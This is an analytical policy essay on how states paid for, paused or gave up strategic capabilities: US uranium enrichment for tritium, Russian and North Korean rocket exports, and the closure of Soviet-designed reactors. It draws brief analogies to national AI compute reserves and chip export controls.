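The government's main strategic reason for wanting an American enrichment plant is its need for tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that increases the power of nuclear weapons. Tritium decays by about 5.5% a year, so the warheads need a continual supply. The government shut its last tritium-producing reactor in 1988 and spent the next decade recovering the gas from dismantled warheads. Now TVA puts rods containing lithium into its reactors for about 18 months at a time, and the government then extracts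 the tritium.

These reactors are power stations that burn low-enriched uranium, but the Energy Department requires their fuel to be "unobligated", meaning that neither the uranium nor the enrichment technology is covered by a promise to a foreign country to use the material only for peaceful purposes. Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company, runs a commercial enrichment plant in New Mexico, but its centrifuges are covered by such a promise. The closure of Paducah therefore left the United States without a new source of fuel for tritium production, even though the country still had a working enrichment plant.

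This is a better strategic argument than anyone made for Concorde, because it is based on a specific capability and a specific danger rather than a sales forecast. The department was also making it by 1998, long before USEC failed.

Even so, the requirement is partly the government's own choice. GAO examined the three agreements that cover foreign enrichment technology in the United States. The agreement for an Australian laser process covers by-products such as tritium, and probably forbids using the fuel to make tritium for weapons. The two agreements for European centrifuges are less clear. One clause limits uranium enriched by the machines to peaceful uses, and a second does the same for any "special nuclear material" made from that uranium, which includes plutonium but not tritium.

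Under a broad reading, the first clause already forbids burning the uranium to make tritium for warheads, which makes the second clause redundant. A narrower reading avoids this by taking the second clause as the limit of the ban, which then covers using the fuel to make plutonium for weapons but not using it to make tritium. Urenco preferred this reading. Its officials told the auditors that a committee of the three European governments had discussed the company's plans to supply TVA in 2005 and placed no restriction on the contract. The State Department replied that a private company's opinion has no weight in interpreting an agreement between governments.

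Officials had a stronger argument about precedent. If the United States made warhead material with fuel covered by a peaceful-use promise, countries that bought American fuel might claim the right to do the same. That would do real harm, though nobody can reliably estimate how much, and the department had sometimes explained this concern only vaguely to Congress. The 1998 review that recommended the rule had assumed "ample supplies" of unobligated American uranium. Because supplies were no longer ample, GAO recommended in 2014 that the department reconsider the rule. The department neither agreed nor disagreed, and it was still applying the rule in 2026.

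Fuel from Urenco is a possible substitute, so the strategic value of an American plant for making tritium depends on how much harm officials think the substitute would do. In 2014 the auditors thought running the Piketon plant might cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year. An official could easily justify that cost if they believed breaking the rule would encourage other countries to build weapons, but could justify much less if they accepted Urenco's reading and thought the precedent harmless.

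### A stock that lasted longer than expected

The other substitute was uranium the government already had. In late 2013 the Energy Department thought its stock of unobligated fuel would last until the mid-2030s if one reactor made tritium, but possibly only until the mid-2020s if it needed two. In May 2014 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons, projected that the fuel would last through 2027. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2018) reports that the NNSA expected to stretch it to between 2038 and 2041. GAO's *Nuclear Fuel* (2026) puts the date in the early 2040s, with two reactors in use. Between 2014 and 2026, the date when the fuel was expected to run out became more than twelve years later.

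The NNSA achieved this partly by saving existing fuel and partly by diluting highly enriched uranium left over from the Cold War. In 2005 the government had declared 200 tonnes of this uranium surplus to the weapons programme's needs, and set aside 160 tonnes for naval reactors and 20 for dilution. The navy has enough to last until the 2050s. Uranium that has been diluted into reactor fuel can no longer power a submarine, and replacing it would require new enrichment. Even so, with this stock available, the department did not need to keep Piketon running in 2015 to have tritium that year or for many years afterwards.

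Officials compared the longer-term alternatives less thoroughly than the sums involved seem to require. The 2018 audit found that the NNSA already favoured a new enrichment plant when it was supposed to be defining the need without assuming a solution. It was also unclear whether the plant was for tritium alone or for every military use of enriched uranium, and the cost estimates were unreliable. When the first part of a formal comparison ended in 2021, the NNSA favoured centrifuges but could not choose between the large design from Piketon and a smaller one from Oak Ridge. In 2024 it decided to develop both, which leaves an alternative if one design fails, and dropped the second part of the comparison.

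### The revival

In 2019 the Energy Department hired Centrus to build 16 large centrifuges at Piketon. They were to make high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), a fuel enriched to between 5 and 19.75% that many new reactor designs need. The department has since committed much larger sums, including awards announced in January 2026 that it pays out only as companies reach milestones.

| Date | Recipient | Sum | Purpose |
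|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to June 2026 | Centrus | About $475 million | 16 large centrifuges and their output of HALEU |
| September 2025 | BWXT | $1.5 billion | Pilot plant with small centrifuges, for military needs |
| September 2025 | Operator of the only American conversion plant | Up to $187.5 million | Turning more uranium into gas for enrichment |
| January 2026 | Centrus | $900 million | HALEU plant |
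| January 2026 | General Matter | $900 million | HALEU plant |
| January 2026 | Orano, a French company | $900 million | Plant for ordinary reactor fuel |
| January 2026 | Global Laser Enrichment | $28 million | Laser enrichment research |

The $475 million was to yield about 1.2 tonnes of HALEU by the end of June 2026, or roughly $400,000 a kilogram. That figure includes the cost of building and testing the machines, so it is a poor guide to prices at a full plant, but the work was clearly not commercial.

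The tritium argument does not explain why the department contracted for the 16 machines in 2019. Under the government's own rule, they cannot make fuel for tritium production, because their rotors contain carbon fibre that is subject to foreign restrictions. Centrus told the auditors that it chose this fibre because it was cheaper. USEC's earlier centrifuges had used only domestic or unrestricted components, so the revived plant was less suited to military purposes than they were. Centrus has since found an American-owned supplier, and the experience of running the machines may still be useful to the NNSA.

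The Department of Energy wanted to create a market for high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU). Companies would not build HALEU plants without orders, while reactor developers could not test their designs or win customers without fuel. Only Russia and China could make HALEU at scale. The department first planned to buy at least 25 tonnes a year and resell it as demand grew. In August 2025 it switched to paying companies to build plants, after officials concluded from negotiations that this would create more capacity.

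It is uncertain whether the reactors will be built. A 2021 industry survey projected that total demand for HALEU would reach 125 tonnes by 2025, but in 2026 the United States still had no HALEU market. GAO found that the department had documented no economic analysis for the $2.7 billion it awarded to the three companies in January 2026. Officials answered that there was no market to analyse, which might justify uncertain estimates but hardly justifies having none.

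The case for Orano's award is stronger. Russia supplied about 20% of America's ordinary enriched uranium in 2024, the year Congress banned Russian imports, and companies can obtain exemptions only until the end of 2027. The danger in this case is that existing power stations could run short of fuel. The recipients also promise jobs, as the backers of most industrial projects do, and World Nuclear News' *US enrichment funding recipients flesh out plans* puts the number in the thousands.

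BWXT's contract is the clearest example of paying for strategic value. The pilot plant in Erwin, Tennessee, will first make a small amount of fuel for tritium production, and should switch to highly enriched uranium for the navy around 2049. In April 2026, the NNSA was also considering a proposal for large centrifuges at Piketon with no restricted parts. Its preliminary cost estimates for the whole enrichment programme are $36.8 billion through 2052 and $140 billion through 2105, including decades of operation and eventual demolition.

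### Was the pause worth it?

Between 2015 and 2019 the United States let its own enrichment technology lapse and relied on its stocks, and it is now paying to rebuild. Keeping a plant open would have required much of the same spending, on staff, electricity and new machines, so the lapse was not necessarily a false economy.

A better comparison is between what the lapse saved and what it added to the cost of rebuilding. Suppose that keeping Piketon open would have cost $200 million a year after sales, for the 15 years from 2015 to 2030, when the NNSA hopes to have its first new fuel from there. With interest at 3%, the money saved would grow to

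200 × (1.03¹⁵ − 1) / 0.03 ≈ $3,720 million.

On these assumptions, the lapse was worthwhile if it added less than about $3.7 billion to the cost of rebuilding. Nobody has published an estimate of that added cost.

Some of the lost capability is hard to restore quickly, even with funding. NNSA officials admit that the government's knowledge of how to manage enrichment has atrophied. In February 2026 no centrifuge built entirely from American parts was running in the country, and only one American-owned company made carbon fibre for the rotors. Reliability is a particular problem, because engineers can establish it only by running many machines for several years.

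A state that relies on a stockpile therefore has to start rebuilding production capacity well before the stockpile runs out. BWXT received its contract in 2025 and expects limited operations at its pilot plant in 2035. The plant will have only a tenth of the capacity that tritium production needs. If the present stockpile lasts until 2041, a ten-year project must begin by 2031. By starting in 2025, the NNSA left about six years for delays to the pilot plant and less for the larger plant that must follow. That margin does not seem excessive, given how often nuclear projects run late.

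### What an AI programme could keep in store

The Americans can wait this long because enriched uranium keeps almost indefinitely. Tritium decays, so it makes sense to store the uranium and make tritium as the warheads need it. An AI compute programme also combines long-lived and short-lived assets. Buildings, power lines and cooling equipment can last for decades, so a state could build these and leave the halls partly empty, provided it could still buy chips when it needed them.

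Chips are more like tritium, although they lose value mainly because better ones appear. Suppose the cost of computing halves every two years. After four years, a reserve of chips bought for $1 billion would do only as much work as $250 million of new chips. Its value would fall by about 29% a year, against 5.5% for tritium. The oil in America's petroleum reserve, to which OpenAI has compared compute, does not become obsolete in this way.

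How much this matters depends on what the chips are for. An old chip can still run the program it ran when it was new, so a government worried about losing access to foreign chips could sensibly keep enough spares for its hospitals, tax office or air defences to last until it found another supplier. A reserve is much less useful for training models that must compete with a rival's, because the rival will be using newer chips, and the state would have to keep buying new ones too.

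A reserve can also be a way to rescue an industry. The Energy Department asked for $150 million in its 2021 budget for a uranium reserve intended to support American mining and conversion companies until the market improved. HSToday reported that GAO could not tell whether the sum was reasonable, because it was unclear how officials had chosen it. If a government bought chips for a reserve from a struggling national manufacturer, a useful test would be whether it would have bought as many from a healthy one.

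Model weights, the numbers that a trained model has learned, cost little to copy and store, but they are useless without chips to run them, and they too become outdated. Skilled staff are harder to preserve. After it stopped paying for Piketon, the Energy Department kept some of its expertise by continuing research on the small centrifuge at Oak Ridge, at a fraction of the cost of a full plant. A government could similarly keep a modest AI computing centre and its engineers at work, and expand the centre if foreign suppliers became unreliable.

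## Russian and North Korean rocket technology sold for hard currency

When its enrichment company failed, the United States could use its stocks of enriched uranium and pay for new plants later. Russia after 1991 had far more rocket factories than its government could afford, and North Korea had few ways of earning dollars except by selling missiles. Both kept their rocket industries going partly through exports. The American government wanted to stop some of these exports, and it eventually paid Russia but refused to pay North Korea.

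### How exports keep a factory open

Suppose a rocket factory spends 100 million a year in local money on keeping its buildings and engineers, and another 50 million on materials and labour for rockets that it sells abroad for $100 million. At an official exchange rate of one to one, the factory loses 50 million a year. But if the government is so short of dollars that it values each one at two units of local money, the exports are worth 200 million and the factory gains 50 million. Foreign sales also cover the cost of keeping the factory open, so the army pays only for the materials and labour in the few rockets it orders.

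Russian industry was in roughly this position in the 1990s. *Russia's Missile Industry and U.S. Nonproliferation Options* (Mizin, 1998) put exports at up to 75% of the defence industry's revenue. Government orders had fallen to between a third and a half of the minimum the industry needed to stay intact. But just 18 firms earned 80% of the export revenue, and an ordinary rocket engineer made $150–250 a month.

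A foreign government that wants such exports to end has to replace the income they bring in. If the factory in the example stops exporting but stays open for the army, the exporting state loses sales worth 200 million and saves 50 million, so it needs at least $75 million a year to agree. If it closes the factory, it saves 150 million and needs only $25 million a year, plus whatever it thinks the factory is worth to its own defence, which may be a very large amount.

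### The Indian contract

In 1991 Glavkosmos, the Soviet agency that sold space technology abroad, signed a $350 million contract to supply the Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO) with cryogenic rocket engines. These engines burn liquid hydrogen, which has to stay extremely cold, and India needed them to lift heavy satellites into high orbits. According to FlightGlobal, the original deal covered two engines and the technology to make more. ISRO had begun its own programme in 1986 but, according to The Wire Science, dropped it for a foreign partnership.

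The contract conflicted with the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), which seven industrial states had set up in 1987. *A Chronology of the Missile Technology Control Regime* (Ozga, 1994) describes it as an informal association without a treaty, and lists India's 1980 test of a satellite launcher among the events that had alarmed Washington. Members agree on guidelines and apply them through their own export laws. The United States now uses its export laws to control advanced AI chips too, but does so unilaterally. The MTCR guidelines cover any rocket that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres or more. That includes satellite launchers, because a rocket that can put a satellite into orbit can also deliver a warhead. The strictest rule forbids members to transfer the means of producing such rockets.

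Moscow was not a member of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), but American law could punish foreign firms that acted against its guidelines. One ISRO official, S. Chandrashekhar, seems to have seen the danger. According to The Week's *The Indo-Soviet cryogenic engine deal and MTCR* (2026), he later said that the contract clearly broke the guidelines and that sanctions were inevitable. On 11 May 1992 the State Department announced, in a statement reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, that all MTCR members considered the sale a breach. The United States imposed sanctions on Glavkosmos and ISRO for two years.

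The engine itself was probably not much of a military threat. According to India Environment Portal's *Russia`s selfish volte face* (1993), a group of 60 scientists, many of them American, pointed out that a rocket cannot be kept fuelled with liquid hydrogen in case of war, and that no country had ever used it to power a ballistic missile. They said that fuelling takes up to three months. The Wire Science puts it at days, but even that would be far too slow for a missile. But Sokolski argues in *Space Technology Transfers and Missile Proliferation* that the technology could have helped India build rockets that reached Beijing and make its missiles more accurate. The scientists' argument about the engine is more convincing, though Sokolski's is stronger for the skills that go with it, such as controlling an upper stage in flight, which missiles also need.

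Many Russians suspected a commercial motive. The newspaper Moscow News blamed an American aerospace lobby that wanted to protect jobs. American rocket makers did fear cheap Russian launches, and the settlement that followed gave them some protection.

### What Russia gave up and what it received

In July 1993 President Yeltsin promised President Clinton that Russia would remove the production technology from its contract with India by 1 November, though it could still sell India finished engines. Russia also agreed to follow the MTCR guidelines, and it joined the regime in August 1995.

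In return, American satellite owners could use Russian rockets, which Washington had effectively kept out of the market. According to Zaborsky's *Economics vs. Nonproliferation* (2000), Russia could launch nine satellites into geostationary orbit by the end of 2000, at prices no more than 7.5% below those of Western companies. The United States also promised $400 million over four years for space hardware and services, including parts for a new international space station and stays by American astronauts on Russia's station, Mir. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Russia to Jointly Build Space Station* described the money as a way to keep a "cash-starved" space programme afloat.

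Yuri Koptev, the head of the Russian Space Agency, defended the decision to cancel almost entirely on revenue at a parliamentary hearing in Moscow. He said good relations with the Americans would bring in about $600 million, compared with $350 million from India, and that cancelling would also remove a future competitor in the launch business. The $600 million was not assured, because Russia had won only the right to compete for launches. Analysts also warned that India might claim $500 million for breach of contract. Pravda asked who would deal with Russia again if it was "so dependent on Uncle Sam".

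India renegotiated instead, so Russia kept some of the Indian business. The American business also grew. In January 1996 the United States raised the quota to between 16 and 20 launches, and Mizin reports that Russian companies earned $700–800 million from launches in 1997 alone. Koptev had complained in 1994 that the $400 million was not enough and that he wanted four times more, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. Space Deal Fails to Satisfy Russia*. Russia probably earned more than that in the end, mainly because demand for satellites boomed.

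The settlement was fairly cheap for the United States because it wanted much of what it was buying. In June 1993 the House of Representatives had come within one vote of cancelling the American space station. A year later, with Russia as a partner, the House backed the redesigned station by more than a hundred votes. The Office of Technology Assessment's *U.S.-Russian Cooperation in Space* (1995) put NASA's purchases from Russia for the fiscal years 1994 to 1997 at nearly $650 million, and projected that Russian help would bring the station's completion forward by 15 months.

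### Whether India got the technology anyway

According to Sokolski, ISRO staff were still in the Russian factories between July and October 1993, and Indian officials claimed that Russia had already transferred more than four-fifths of the production technology. An Indian minister said Russia had also sent drawings of the engine that September, which would let India build its own within a few years. The American government overlooked all this because Russia had until November to change the contract. In June 1994, visitors from Motorola found a detailed six-foot model of the Indian rocket in a Moscow factory. Their hosts explained they were teaching the Indians to fit the Russian engine stage to it.

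Even if India had most of what it needed, it was slow to use it. FlightGlobal reported in 1995 that the new contract covered two mock-ups and seven flight-ready engines, and that almost half of India's $330 million space budget was going to the new rocket. The first flight of an Indian-built cryogenic stage failed in April 2010. The second put a satellite into orbit in January 2014, more than twenty years after Yeltsin's promise.

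Indian officials may have exaggerated how much they had received, to reassure people at home. Perhaps the drawings were genuine but of limited use without Russian engineers to explain them. The seven Russian engines must also have made an Indian one less urgent. The settlement probably delayed India by some years, but it is hard to be more precise because nobody knows how quickly ISRO would have learnt with full Russian help.

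### The industry that survived

The United States never asked Russia to give up making rockets, and its payments helped Russia keep making them. *U.S.-Russian Cooperation in Human Space Flight* (Logsdon and Millar, 2001) collected the views of ten specialists for an assessment commissioned by NASA. One said that Western contracts had "kept the industry alive" and turned its leading firms from weapons to civilian products. Another saw a real risk of propping up the military. By then the Russian defence ministry and the space agency were jointly funding dual-use satellites, so it was hard to pay for civilian work without supporting military work. A government that rented another state's data centres to persuade it to stop exporting AI chips would have the same difficulty.

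Most of the few hundred million dollars a year went to Russian missile companies with Western partners. Mizin calls these companies leaders and distinguishes them from aspirants, which were still looking for partners, and "pariahs", which had neither foreign partners nor orders at home. The Russian security service accused one of the pariahs, NPO Trud, of trying to sell missile engine parts to Iran disguised as gas pipeline equipment. In January 1998 the United States sanctioned seven Russian organisations for helping Iran's missile programme, and a year later it sanctioned three more for sharing nuclear and missile technology with Iran.

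Several of Logsdon and Millar's specialists took the good record of the firms working on the space station as evidence that the payments worked. That is plausible, since those firms had a lot to lose, but they also had the best products and connections and might have needed Iranian money less anyway. One specialist thought that Russian officials and scientists seeking Western money had stirred up much of the fear that engineers would leave for hostile countries.

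Washington tried to deal with the pariahs by tying the whole industry's launch quota to the Russian government's behaviour. *Prepared Statement by John Holum Before the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee Hearing* (1999) explained that only the Russian government could stop every firm. In late 1998 the Americans refused to go above 16 launches unless Russia did more about Iran. Russia replied that if the Americans wanted stricter export controls, they should allow 25. In July 1999 the Russian parliament passed an export control law, and Clinton raised the quota to 20.

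Zaborsky concludes that the quota was a powerful bargaining chip at first but could not remain one for decades. American satellite companies were short of rockets and wanted the quota abolished. As the United States came to need Russian launches more, it became less able to threaten to restrict them.

### North Korea's price

On 16 June 1998, North Korea's state news agency announced that the country's missile exports were "aimed at obtaining foreign money we need at present", in the translation given by the Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 16 June, 1998* (1998). The agency said that if the United States wanted the exports to end, it should lift its economic embargo and pay compensation for the lost sales. The government said it developed missiles for a different reason, the military threat from abroad.

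The State Department estimated that North Korea had earned nearly $1 billion from missile sales over the previous decade, according to the Wisconsin Project's *North Korea Missile Update 2000* (2000). That averages about $100 million a year, though annual sales could have varied widely. The estimate has no range, even though the trade was secret, and it measures sales rather than profit.

North Korea asked for far more than this. In August 1998 its officials told visiting congressional staff that compensation should be $500 million a year, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Time To Stop North Korea's Missile Blackmail*. By July 2000 the demand was $1 billion a year, about ten times the estimated sales. Even if the State Department had missed half the trade, the demand would still have been about five times actual sales. North Korea's negotiator, Jang Chang Chon, said the money was for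 "political and economic losses", so he was evidently asking for more than the lost income. He may also have started high, expecting to settle for less.

### Five rounds of talks

The two governments held five rounds of missile talks between April 1996 and July 2000, which Whitehair, in *Chronology of U.S.–North Korean Missile Diplomacy*, sets out in order. In the first, the Americans suggested that North Korea follow the MTCR guidelines, and the North Koreans reportedly asked to be compensated. The Americans later offered to relax economic sanctions. North Korea replied in October 1998 that they had already promised this in 1994, when it agreed to freeze its nuclear programme in return for fuel oil and two new reactors. (Western governments were also offering money in those years to close Soviet-designed reactors in Europe.)

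The United States imposed missile sanctions on North Korean firms several times, but these were largely symbolic because it already banned most trade with the country. It had more leverage over Russia, which stood to lose a growing share of the world's launch business.

At the last round, in Kuala Lumpur, the American negotiator Robert Einhorn again refused to pay. According to the Arms Control Association, he said that North Korea should not receive cash for "stopping what it shouldn't be doing in the first place". The risk was that other countries would start selling missiles in order to be paid to stop. The American government was then planning a missile defence system, partly because of North Korea, that Energy Daily priced at $60 billion, enough to cover the compensation of $1 billion a year for sixty years. But the payments would have ended only the exports. North Korea would have kept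 its own missiles, so the United States would have had nearly as much reason to build the defences.

The Nautilus Institute's *For Sale* (1998) recounts how Israel tried to arrange a missile deal with North Korea in 1993 and dropped it at American request.

In July 2000, the North Korean leader Kim Jong Il reportedly made a cheaper offer, telling President Putin that North Korea would end its missile programme if other countries launched two or three of its satellites a year at their own expense. Sokolski gives a price of $25–85 million per launch, so this would have cost $50–255 million a year. The Pentagon was willing to consider launching the satellites but not to supply rockets. Kim told South Korean media executives in August that he had made the proposal "in humor", though excerpts from the same speech seem to confirm the offer.

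In October Kim's deputy visited Washington, and Madeleine Albright, the secretary of state, went to Pyongyang, where Kim told her that he would not test the long-range Taepo Dong-1 again. But when Clinton left office in January 2001, the two sides still disagreed about how to check compliance and what to do about missiles already in service. George W. Bush's administration did not continue the talks from where they had stopped. The change of president explains why the talks ended when they did, but the dispute over compensation had already taken up more than four years.

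### What was for sale

The two governments were willing to sell different things.

| What might stop | Russia | North Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Exports of finished engines or missiles | Continued, with seven flight engines for India | On offer for $500 million to $1 billion a year |
| Exports of the means to make them | Given up in 1993 for launch access and paid work | Part of the same offer |
| The capability itself | Not requested, and partly preserved by the payments | Refused for cash, but perhaps available for satellite launches |

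A simple rule would be that payment works when the motive is money and fails when it is security. The Russian settlement supports the first half of this rule, with some reservations. Koptev decided by comparing two sums of money, and Russia kept the main part of the bargain, though perhaps late and incompletely. But Russia received more than money. Mizin notes that its government also wanted to look "civilized" and to become a respected member of the international community, and a place in the space station helped with that.

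North Korea said it exported rocket technology purely for money, but it and the United States reached no deal to end the exports. The United States never offered cash, so this does not show that payment fails. Einhorn objected to paying on principle and might well have refused even at a tenth of the price.

The evidence on security is mixed. In Kuala Lumpur, Jang refused to stop developing missiles for self-defence but remained willing to discuss exports for enough money, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-N. Korea Talks End in Stalemate*. Yet in September 1999 North Korea had agreed to suspend its long-range tests while talks continued, and the United States had agreed to lift some sanctions. An Arms Control Association article attributes North Korea's lack of ballistic missile tests between May 1993 and August 1998 to restraint in the hope of a deal. A shortage of money could also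 explain the gap, as could the chance to learn from customers, since Pakistan tested a missile of North Korean design in April 1998. Still, a government that arms itself out of fear may accept limits if the other side offers to make it safer. William Perry, Clinton's envoy, reportedly offered normal relations in 1999 and possibly some form of security guarantee.

The clearest difference between the two cases is that the United States could pay Russia by buying things Americans wanted. Congress could vote for a space station, and American companies got their satellites launched. North Korea made nothing that American buyers wanted, so any payment would have looked like a ransom.

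## Soviet-designed reactors under pressure to close

While the United States was bargaining over rockets, Western governments were trying to close nuclear power stations in the former Soviet Union and Eastern Europe. Unlike missiles, which endanger other countries only if someone fires them, a reactor can contaminate other countries by accident. When one of the four reactors at Chernobyl, in Ukraine, exploded in April 1986, radioactive dust spread as far as Scandinavia. Safety-motivated pressure means demands to slow, limit or close a programme because of the harm it may cause. The campaign that followed Chernobyl is the closest historical example of such pressure on something a state could not easily do without.

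Unlike Concorde, most of these reactors were worth running on economic grounds. The Soviet Union had already paid to build them, and the governments that inherited them regarded their electricity as cheap. Under the continuation rule, a government in this position keeps a reactor open unless it gives enough weight to the expected harm, D, or somebody changes the other terms.

### Why some reactors were beyond repair

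GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2000) counted 59 Soviet-designed power reactors in eight countries. Western experts thought 25 of them fell well below international standards and could not be upgraded at a reasonable cost. Fourteen of these were RBMKs, the Chernobyl type, which the Wilson Center says grew out of military reactors for making plutonium. The other eleven were VVER-440 Model 230s, an early design cooled by pressurised water.

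Neither type had a containment structure, the steel-lined concrete dome that holds in radioactive material if other safeguards fail. Both types also had poor emergency cooling and too few backup systems. GAO traced these faults to Soviet designers putting production before safety and relying on operators to prevent accidents. Better training and instruments could reduce the danger, but adding a dome to a working power station would be expensive.

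In 1992 the G-7 group of rich industrial countries adopted a programme to make Soviet-designed reactors safer and close the worst of them as early as practicable. The programme set no closing dates and did not make aid conditional on closure. In 1993 the World Bank and other institutions estimated that replacing the highest-risk reactors would cost about $21 billion. By late 1999 donors had contributed $1.9 billion, for safety improvements rather than replacement.

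Experts from four European countries and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) told GAO that this aid had encouraged owners to keep the reactors running. The continuation rule predicts this, since better equipment lowers D, and free equipment lowers C as well. Suppose a reactor earns a surplus of 50 a year and its government puts the expected harm at 60 a year, so it plans to close the reactor in ten years. If donors then halve the risk, the expected harm falls to 30 a year, which is less than the surplus, and the government decides to keep the reactor open. If it runs for another thirty years instead of ten, the total expected harm rises from 600 to 900.

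The donors saw that their aid could help keep these reactors running. In June 1999 the American Energy Department refused to replace a steam valve at a Model 230 plant in Russia because the new valve might have prolonged the plant's life. But the month before, Russia's economy minister had thanked the donors for helping to modernise its reactors, including those they wanted closed. A British expert told GAO that donors had to go on reducing the risk anyway. That seems right if the owner was not going to close the reactor soon, which was a fair assumption in Russia's case.

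### Chernobyl

The Soviet authorities restarted Chernobyl's other three reactors after the accident. One of them closed for good after a fire in 1991. Ukraine, by then independent, had decided to close the remaining two but reversed the decision in 1993. These two reactors supplied 5% of the country's electricity, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Is Due to Be Closed by the Year 2000*, and repairing the fire-damaged unit would have raised this to about 7%. Ukraine depended heavily on nuclear power but got most of it from other plants.

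In July 1994 the G-7 was considering $1.8 billion in aid. The Moscow Times' *Chernobyl Aid Deal Divides G-7 Leaders* reports that the choice was awkward because Ukraine wanted new reactors in return for closing the old ones. In April 1995 President Leonid Kuchma promised to close Chernobyl by 2000. European credits to help Ukraine pay for imported oil and gas had depended on such a promise.

Ukraine and the G-7 had not yet settled the price of closing Chernobyl. Prime minister Yevhen Marchuk said Ukraine would modernise the two reactors rather than close them unless it received $4 billion. In October, Reeves (1995) reported in *Ukraine drops its price to shut Chernobyl* that Ukraine had relaxed this demand. The *Memorandum of Understanding between The Governments of The G-7 Countries*, which the G-7 and Ukraine signed that December, listed $2,307 million, made up of $1,809 million in loans,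 some of which still needed approval, and $498 million in grants. The grants included $349 million for nuclear safety and decommissioning, and $4 million for planning how to help the workforce of about 6,000.

According to Down To Earth's *Chernobyl impasse solved*, the total covered only what the donors had already agreed to provide, and the wording was deliberately ambiguous so that both sides could claim victory. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chernobyl* noted that the memorandum was not legally binding either. A Ukrainian deputy energy minister later told GAO that the G-7 had committed itself to helping finish two half-built reactors, Khmelnitsky 2 and Rovno 4, but the text commits it only to working with lenders on preparing loans for them, on the principle of least cost. The head of Ukraine's state nuclear company, quoted by Nuclear Engineering International, warned that if the European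 Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD) did not meet its obligations, "we shall continue working".

Ukraine closed one of the two reactors in 1996. The G-7 welcomed this as part of the agreement, but GAO reported that Ukraine could not afford to replace the reactor's worn-out parts, so it might have closed anyway.

When GAO's auditors visited Chernobyl in October 1999, the staff had not received wages for two months and the director thought the power station should stay open. The United States was building a heating plant there for the workers who would dismantle the station. The heating plant was four months behind schedule, partly because the local fire department was withholding permits over money that Chernobyl owed it. According to American project staff, Chernobyl's managers were in no hurry to settle the dispute because they did not want the station to close.

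The auditors had called closure in 2000 uncertain, but Ukraine closed the last Chernobyl reactor that December, 14 years after the accident and eight after the G-7 adopted its programme. It did not wait for the two replacement reactors, which started up in 2004. Ukraine could tolerate losing one old reactor because it had 13 others and wanted Western loans for many other purposes.

### The price of joining the European Union

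Lithuania would find closure much harder. Its Ignalina plant had two large RBMKs, and nuclear power supplied 83% of the country's electricity in 1997. In 1994, in connection with a $38 million grant for safety improvements, Lithuania agreed to shut down one of the reactors by mid-1998 unless its own safety authority granted a new licence, which the authority did.

In a similar bargain in 1993, Bulgaria accepted $28 million and agreed to close the four Model 230 reactors at its Kozloduy plant by 1998, provided it had replacement energy. It could not afford any, so the reactors kept running. An EBRD official told GAO that such grants were too small to determine whether a country closed a reactor.

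Then the European Union made closure a condition of membership. According to World Nuclear Association's *Early Soviet Reactors and EU Accession*, the European Commission applied this condition to eight reactors in Lithuania, Bulgaria and Slovakia, despite the extensive work their owners had done on them. Bulgaria closed two of these reactors at the end of 2002. Its cabinet had agreed that September to close the other two as well, and the accession treaty of 2005 made this binding, according to BTA's *Bulgaria Agrees to Decommission Kozloduy Units 3, 4* (2025). They closed on the last day of 2006, hours before Bulgaria joined. Lithuania joined in May 2004 and closed its first reactor at the end of that year and its second at the end of 2009.

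The governments accepted grants in the 1990s and kept their reactors, then closed the same reactors once membership depended on it, which is strong evidence that membership mattered. Their economies had also recovered by then, which made the loss easier to bear. But recovery cannot be the whole explanation, because Russia, which recovered too but had no prospect of membership, still runs two of its Model 230s at Kola in the Arctic and plans to keep them going until they are 60 years old.

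Like the launch rights and space contracts that Russia received in the Glavkosmos settlement, membership was worth more to the recipient than what it gave up. Membership was also much harder to replace, because no one else could offer anything like it.

It is less obvious why Lithuania closed its second reactor, more than five years after joining the EU. It had not built the nuclear plant meant to replace Ignalina, and still has not. President Valdas Adamkus had said that a new plant would be running before the second reactor closed, but Bellona (2005), an environmental organisation, reported that experts thought the timetable unrealistic.

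In October 2008 Lithuania held a referendum on keeping the reactor open until a replacement was ready. About nine in ten voters said yes, but turnout was just under the required half, so the result did not count. Even a valid result would not have changed the accession treaty. Lithuania could have broken the treaty and fought the Commission in court, but the EU was paying for most of the dismantling at Ignalina. As with Concorde, a treaty held a government to a decision it might not have made again.

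Lithuania was reluctant to close its reactors permanently. Until June 2014, more than nine years after the first reactor was shut down, a Lithuanian law prohibited making its closure irreversible before the money for that stage of the work was assured, according to a footnote in the European Court of Auditors' *EU nuclear decommissioning assistance programmes in Lithuania, Bulgaria and Slovakia* (2016).

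### Was Kozloduy safe by then?

Few people defended Bulgaria's two oldest units, and a senior official of the country's own nuclear safety agency told GAO that their design had faults that nobody could fix. But Bulgaria claimed that its later upgrades had made units 3 and 4 safe, and that claim is hard to dismiss. The Commission had judged in 1997 that owners could not bring such reactors up to standard at a reasonable cost. If Bulgaria had since spent the money, the cost no longer mattered, and inspectors could have judged the reactors in their upgraded state.

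The upgraded reactors still had no full containment structure. American experts told GAO that owners of Soviet-designed reactors were misusing probabilistic risk assessments, which estimate how often a particular chain of failures would lead to an accident. These assessments help find weak points, but the final figure depends heavily on the data and assumptions. Lithuanian officials had quoted one such figure at a conference in a way that several of the experts found misleading.

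The Commission's position also had a political advantage, because a rule that covered every reactor of a given design prevented each applicant from negotiating its own exception. Bulgaria may therefore have lost two acceptably safe reactors, and people who lived near them had reason to feel that nobody had examined their case on its merits.

### Whether the aid covered the losses

Kozloduy was Bulgaria's cheapest source of electricity. Nuclear power's share of Bulgarian generation fell from over 40% in 2006 to about a third in 2007, and the country lost much of its trade in electricity exports to its neighbours. In DefenceTalk's *Bulgaria shuts down nuclear reactors ahead of EU entry*, the plant's production director, Kiril Nikolov, called the €550 million then due from the EU "ridiculous". He said the plant had lost capacity worth €3–4 billion, and he expected its prices to rise by 19%.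 The energy minister, Rumen Ovcharov, wanted twice the promised compensation unless Bulgaria could reopen the two newer units, according to World Nuclear News' *EU accession brings early reactor closures*.

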